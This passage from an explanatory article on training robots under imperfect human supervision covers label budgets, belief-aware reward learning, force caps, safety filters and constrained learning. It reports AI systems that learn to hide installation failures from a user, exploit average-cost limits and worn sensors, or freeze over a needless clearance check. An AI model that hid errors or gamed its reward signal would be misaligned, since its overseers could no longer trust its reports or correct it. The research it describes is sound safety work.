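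People may also prefer to give feedback in words rather than numbers. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), 11 volunteers gave feedback on a robot that touched their arm or abdomen. Ten preferred describing the contact to adjusting its magnitude. They found describing it less mentally demanding, though it was also less precise. The group was small and young, and unlike a supervisor with a screen, they could feel the robot.

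Richer labels take more time to collect. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators compare two videos on several criteria, and for some tasks they write the criteria themselves. An annotator could then record that the robot slammed the glass onto the shelf, which a success label leaves out. But if the annotator adds "grips gently" as a criterion, comparisons on it will be guesses unless the screen also shows the grip force.

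Touch sensors also need upkeep. Li and colleagues describe them as fragile and recalibrate theirs for each session to correct drift. If a worn sensor loses a third of its sensitivity, a squeeze of 60 N registers as 40 N. When the reward penalises high readings, this wear raises the robot's score, just as tampering would.

In a home, people may accept or reject these options based on privacy. Another kitchen camera would record the family as well as the robot. A log of grip forces reveals much less about the family and is also more useful in the case of the glass. Delayed feedback could be surprisingly intrusive, because somebody would have to track what the household did with each glass.

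### Mixing cheap and costly labels

Inspecting a glass takes longer than watching a clip, so engineers with a fixed budget have to choose between many poor labels and a few good ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using language models that answered yes-or-no questions about short texts. A correct label cost a notional $1, while a label from a much smaller model, which was sometimes wrong, cost $0.10. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget.

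| Budget | Share of labels that were cheap in the best mix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Buying only cheap labels worked best on a very small budget, buying only correct ones worked best on a large budget, and a mixture worked best in between. At $257, the best mix was roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones. Mallen and Belrose also tried using the correct labels on the examples where the model was least certain after the first stage. This raised accuracy at that budget from 77 to 79 per cent, a difference within the variation between runs.

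These results depend on the larger model already containing much of the relevant information, which even flawed labels can bring out. A reward model that receives only clips has no information about which glasses are cracked. The errors in clip labels are also systematic, because the labels miss every hidden crack. Choosing uncertain cases for inspection could make this worse, since a model trained on such labels may make confident predictions about clips that hide cracks. Some inspections should therefore be random.

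Inspecting glasses for cracks would be much more useful if the robot also kept a force log, because each inspection would help engineers judge every grip of similar force. Suppose they have 2,000 executions and inspect the glass after 200 of them, chosen at random. They could learn from these how the chance of a crack depends on the peak force, then apply the result to the logs of the other 1,800. Because this estimate uses only inspected glasses, the mistaken clip labels can't dilute it as they did in the calculation with an average score. The force log would not help with harms that leave no trace in it, such as a lens scratched by a hidden burr in the gripper.

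## Learning safely when some harms stay out of view

Some harms, such as a scratch from a hidden burr in the gripper, will escape every sensor and inspection an engineer can afford. The engineer can still allow for them by correcting for the supervisor's mistaken beliefs, by imposing limits that approval can't override, or by making the robot act cautiously where nobody can check.

### Training on what the supervisor believed

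Ordinary approval training treats a choice between two clips as a verdict on what happened in them. Belief-aware training treats it as a verdict on what the supervisor thought had happened. The engineer supplies an estimate of the supervisor's belief $B(s \mid o)$. Software then proposes a return $\tilde G(s)$ for every course of events, averages these returns under the belief, and predicts the choice:

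$$\hat P[o^1 \succ o^2] = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_s B(s \mid o^1)\,\tilde G(s) - \sum_s B(s \mid o^2)\,\tilde G(s)\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Training adjusts $\tilde G$ until the predictions match the recorded choices. In the earlier example, ordinary training gives every fast clip 8.5 points. Belief-aware training searches for separate values for an intact glass and a cracked one, whose weighted average is 8.5 when a crack is 10 per cent likely.

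Lang and colleagues tried this method on four versions of their two software-installation tasks, one to install CUDA and the other to install NumPy, a numerical library. They gave the method the simulated user's exact beliefs and choice probabilities.

| Task | What the user believes when the log is silent | Ordinary training | Belief-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
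| CUDA | 90% chance that the assistant hid a failure | Installs with a normal log | Skips the installation (best) |
| NumPy | 90% chance that the installation worked | Skips the installation | Installs with a normal log (best) |
| NumPy | 10% chance that the installation worked | Installs with a long log | Installs with a normal log (best) |

Belief-aware training found the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the first because several sets of values fitted the feedback equally well. The second case had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck, so only the two NumPy cases support the method.

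Nobody knows a real supervisor's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief causes an error in the inferred values that is at most proportional to it. The multiplier can be large, though. Suppose a crack really loses 15 points and the supervisor suspects one with probability $p$. Comparisons with steel cups then reveal a loss of $15p$ points, and an engineer who assumes a suspicion of $\hat p$ infers a penalty of

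$$\hat D = \frac{15\,p}{\hat p}.$$

A one-percentage-point error in the engineer's estimate of the supervisor's suspicion distorts the inferred penalty much more when the supervisor hardly suspects anything. If the engineer assumes 11 per cent when the real suspicion is 10, the inferred penalty is 13.6 points, which is close to the true one. If the engineer assumes 2 per cent when the real suspicion is 1, the inferred penalty is only 7.5 points.

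The robot may still choose correctly. Fast handling cracks 40 per cent of the glasses, so the robot chooses slow handling whenever the inferred penalty is above 7.5. The engineer can therefore overestimate the suspicion by less than a factor of two without changing this choice, and an underestimate only makes the robot gentler.

A more serious limitation is that the method recovers how bad a crack is, but not which executions caused one. Lang and colleagues' software tracks the full state, so it can apply the corrected values directly. A robot trained only on clips can't use those values until someone measures how often each grip cracks a glass.

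Lang and Forré relax the requirement to know the evaluator's belief exactly. They allow a broader model if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one could. This may leave more ambiguity about the values, but if none remains, the inferred values are still correct. Their example has a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from below and can't tell some positions from their mirror images. If the engineer knows that the evaluator doesn't care about orientation, the feedback determines the evaluator's values. Otherwise, the engineer couldn't detect a reward for pressing beside the button in one position and an equal penalty in the mirror-image position, because the two would cancel out in the feedback.

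In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a code reviewer overlooks a security flaw in a program, so the feedback is consistent with values that reward such flaws. Adding a second program whose flaw the reviewer does notice removes the ambiguity, even though the reviewer still misreads the first. An engineer might get the same result with the glass by adding a clip of one with a crack wide enough to see, provided the supervisor minds a hairline crack just as much. Lang and Forré's idea of using large general-purpose models to represent people's beliefs is still only a proposal.

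### Force and speed caps

A cap on force doesn't depend on what the supervisor believes. In *FORCA*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Fable 5 write, run and revise programs for a real robot arm with a force sensor at its wrist. If the force reached 30 N, the run stopped and counted as a failure, however good the result looked.

The same experiments show how hard it is to choose the number. For peeling a cucumber, Tan and colleagues put the highest acceptable force at 10 N. A version of the agent that received no force readings spent 13.4 per cent of its peeling time above that, compared with 2.7 per cent for the version that did. The 30 N stop permits everything in between. But when an early program capped the force on a door handle at 10 N, the handle turned only 18 degrees, and the latch released at 61 to 65. (The next revision changed the direction of the push,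 so the cap may not have been the only problem.)

Grip force has the same difficulty. To hold an object of mass $m$ between two fingers with friction coefficient $\mu$, each finger must press with at least

$$F = \frac{mg}{2\mu}.$$

With a friction coefficient of $\mu = 0.4$, lifting a 60-gram egg takes about 0.7 N of grip force, and lifting a two-kilogram pan takes about 25 N. If the egg cracks at 20 N, no single force cap can protect it and still let the robot lift the pan. A limit of 200 N, like the one Fan and colleagues used for contact with furniture, would protect a sturdy table but not the egg. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user change what a robot must avoid by supplying an image at run time. That helps with visible hazards, but a picture of an egg doesn't show how much force it can take.

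A cap also covers only what its sensor measures, and a wrist sensor doesn't measure how hard the fingers squeeze. Tan and colleagues' programs read the force every 10 milliseconds, and the 20-millisecond impact in the earlier example peaks about 10 milliseconds after contact, so a program might get its first alarming reading only after the damage was done.

A speed cap acts before contact. With the stiffness and moving mass from that example, keeping the impact below 30 N means

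$$v \le \frac{30}{\sqrt{km}} \approx 4.7 \text{ cm/s},$$

so the arm would take 21 seconds to cross a metre. This is probably too slow for the whole task but reasonable for the last few centimetres. It does nothing about a slow squeeze.

### Filters that change unsafe commands

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. One common type uses a function $h(x)$ that is positive when the robot's state $x$ is safe, such as the distance to an obstacle. If the policy's command $a$ satisfies

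$$\dot h(x, a) + \alpha h(x) \ge 0,$$

the filter passes it on. Otherwise, the filter sends the closest command that does. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, a gripper 10 cm from the obstacle may approach at up to 20 cm per second, and one that is 1 cm away at up to 2 cm per second. If the distance measurements and the model of the robot's motion are accurate, the gripper never reaches the obstacle.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested a filter of this type on a real Franka arm. The robot had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle was always on the direct path. They trained two vision-language-action models on equal numbers of demonstrations of different kinds and ran each combination 20 times. The last two columns give the share of sponge and drawer runs, respectively, that succeeded without a collision.

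| Demonstrations | Filter | Runs without a collision | $\pi_{0.5}$ | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | No | 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Direct path | Yes | 100% | 5%, 5% | 40%, 40% |
| Several different paths | Yes | 100% | 65%, 75% | 75%, 70% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | Yes | 100% | 75%, 90% | 75%, 90% |

The filter prevented every collision in these 240 runs, but it also often stopped policies trained on ordinary demonstrations from completing the task. It pushed the arm into positions that were absent from the training data, and the policy couldn't continue from them. Training on more varied demonstrations largely fixed this. The filter was still needed, because without it the $\pi_{0.5}$ policies trained on the more varied demonstrations avoided collisions in only 80 and 65 per cent of sponge runs, and less often with unfamiliar obstacles.

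This is the strongest physical evidence for any of the remedies here, but it concerns only one kind of harm. The filter uses a colour-and-depth camera to model the obstacle and the end of the arm as ellipsoids. It would not prevent the elbow from hitting a shelf, the arm from hitting an obstacle the software fails to detect, or the gripper from squeezing too hard.

### When the filter cannot sense the danger

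For many harms, nobody can write down a function like $h$, but an engineer can train a filter on examples instead. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a method that needs only observations labeled as failure or no failure. The filter works on a latent state, a compressed description that a neural network computes from the camera images. If the danger doesn't appear in the images, or the network discards it, the filter can't respond to it.

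*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this with a pan of wax on a hotplate. A real robot arm held the pan, and the filter was supposed to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. The filter did so in all 20 trials with colour and infrared cameras, but failed in 85 per cent of trials with the colour camera alone.

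When Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe cases equal weight, a simple classifier that used colour camera images was 63 per cent accurate at judging overheating, compared with 98 per cent for infrared. Without that weighting, the colour camera would have looked adequate, with an accuracy of 87 per cent, mostly because overheating was rare.

They then trained a third filter to predict infrared images from colour ones. Using only the colour camera at run time, it lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The colour images didn't show how hot the wax was, so the filter acted earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but not how to recognise when the danger was close. Engineers might similarly use force sensors in the laboratory to train filters for cheaper robots that have none, and accept some unnecessary caution.

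### Constraints during training

Constrained reinforcement learning puts the limit into training. Let $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ be the average apparent return, $C(\pi)$ the average safety cost and $d$ the highest average cost the engineers will accept. A standard method solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - \lambda\bigl(C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises for as long as the cost is above $d$, so the penalty isn't fixed and a policy can't simply gain enough approval to outweigh it. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that SafeVLA applies constrained reinforcement learning to vision-language-action models.

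The constraint holds only on average. Suppose the engineers rely on the trusting supervisor, who prefers fast handling, and allow cracks in 5 per cent of executions. Fast handling cracks 40 per cent of the glasses, so the best permitted policy uses the fast grip one time in eight:

$$0.125 \times 0.4 = 0.05.$$

The robot meets the constraint while causing as many cracks as the limit allows. *VLSA* (2025), which introduced the filter design that Huang and colleagues used, makes the related objection that constrained training doesn't enforce the limit once the robot is running.

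*ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that such training often leaves violations or makes robots too cautious. Its method estimates the region from which the robot can still stay safe, then trains the robot to pursue reward inside that region and focus on recovery near its edge. Across five benchmarks, it lowered safety cost by 57 per cent on average and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points over SafeVLA.

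These methods still need a cost signal that reflects the harm. *ShieldVLA* gets its safety scores from a vision-language model, and *SafeDojo* (2026) gets its costs from a model that predicts future video. If the crack doesn't show in the images, its cost is zero and the constraint never applies to it.

### Caution without a named harm

An engineer who can't list every harm can penalise disturbance in general. One version compares the final scene $s$ with the scene $s_0$ that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing, and subtracts a penalty for the difference:

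$$r' = r - \kappa\, d(s, s_0).$$

This could discourage harms that nobody thought to specify, such as scratches, spills and worn hinges, because the robot does less damage when it touches and moves fewer things. But the comparison depends on what $d$ measures. If it measures displacement, a crack in the glass adds no penalty, and the robot has to touch the glass to do the job.

Too strong a penalty makes the robot idle. If placing the glass earns 7 points and requires the robot to move two jars, a penalty above 3.5 points per jar makes standing still the better choice. Luo and colleagues tried a rule against moving unnamed objects in their drawer task, and it also eliminated most of the robot's successes. In one of Tan and colleagues' programs, the robot never moved because the agent had written a check that required 5 cm of clearance and the measured clearance was 4.9 cm.

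Slowing the arm when it is out of the supervisor's view is a more targeted precaution. It softens any impact, even if nobody knows what the arm might hit. The rule should be built into the controller, because a reward for speed would otherwise train the policy to ignore it. This also avoids the need to give the policy the location of the supervisor's camera, which it could exploit.

Kim and colleagues measured how often a safety filter blocks harmless actions when a robot can't tell them from dangerous ones. The robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the filter blocked the movement if the predicted chance of a spill exceeded a threshold. They used 50 recorded spills to set the threshold so that the filter should miss about 12 per cent of spills. With a full bottle, it allowed 14 per cent of pours, with or without touch sensing. With an empty bottle, it blocked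 82 per cent of the harmless pours when it used only a camera and 40 per cent when it also used touch.

Better use of existing images can help a filter refuse fewer safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared three filters that missed hazards equally often. The one with a separate image encoder, trained only on safety labels, refused about half as many safe actions as the other two.

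Uncertainty about what the supervisor values calls for similar caution. Lang and colleagues suggest research on algorithms that act conservatively when several sets of values are consistent with the feedback. One possible rule is to choose the policy with the best worst case. In the earlier glass example, a robot following this rule would choose the slow grip, because fast handling is worth less than slow handling under one of the three sets of values. However, the feedback is also consistent with a crack being far worse than in any of those sets. Without a limit on how bad a crack could be, the robot would reject even a grip that cracks one glass in a million, and would do nothing.

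### Asking first

A robot could also ask before a step it can't undo. If the step goes wrong with probability $q$ and loses $L$ points, and a person would always answer correctly, a question that costs $c$ points is worthwhile when

$$qL > c.$$

If moving an object carries a 5 per cent risk of losing it and asking first deducts 1 point, the robot should ask before moving an heirloom worth 150 points, but not an ordinary glass worth 15. Even for the heirloom, 19 of 20 questions turn out to be unnecessary. People who get many such questions may start approving without looking.

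The answer is also useless if the person has no more information than the robot. A remote supervisor sees the same opaque bottle the robot does, but someone in the kitchen can pick it up. The exchange before the Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin shows that a person can answer incorrectly.

### Which remedy for which harm

| Remedy | Hidden harms it can reduce | What engineers must know first | Evidence from physical robots |
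|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-aware training | Those the supervisor suspects, once somebody has measured how often they occur | The supervisor's beliefs, at least roughly | None in Lang and colleagues' tests, which simulated software tasks |
| Force and speed caps | Excessive force at the sensor, and hard impacts | A safe limit for each object | Tan and colleagues used a 30 N stop, but didn't compare runs without it |
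| Safety filters | Collisions, and other harms that the filter can sense | Obstacle positions or labelled failures | Huang and colleagues on collisions, Kim and colleagues on heat and spills |
| Constrained learning | Those included in the safety cost | A cost for each harm and an acceptable average | The *ShieldVLA* comparison with SafeVLA used benchmarks |
| General caution | Some that nobody named, if they result from contact, speed or an irreversible step | What the task has to disturb, where the view is blocked and which steps are irreversible | Kim and colleagues on blocking uncertain pours; Luo and colleagues tested their movement rule in simulation |

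For the glass, the most practical choice is probably to cap finger force a little above what the robot needs to hold it. This requires a force sensor in the gripper, or a motor whose current gives a good estimate of the force, but nobody has to review the readings. The robot could find the necessary force by tightening its grip until the glass stops slipping. If the glass has a flaw that makes it crack below that force, the only safe option is to leave it on the counter.
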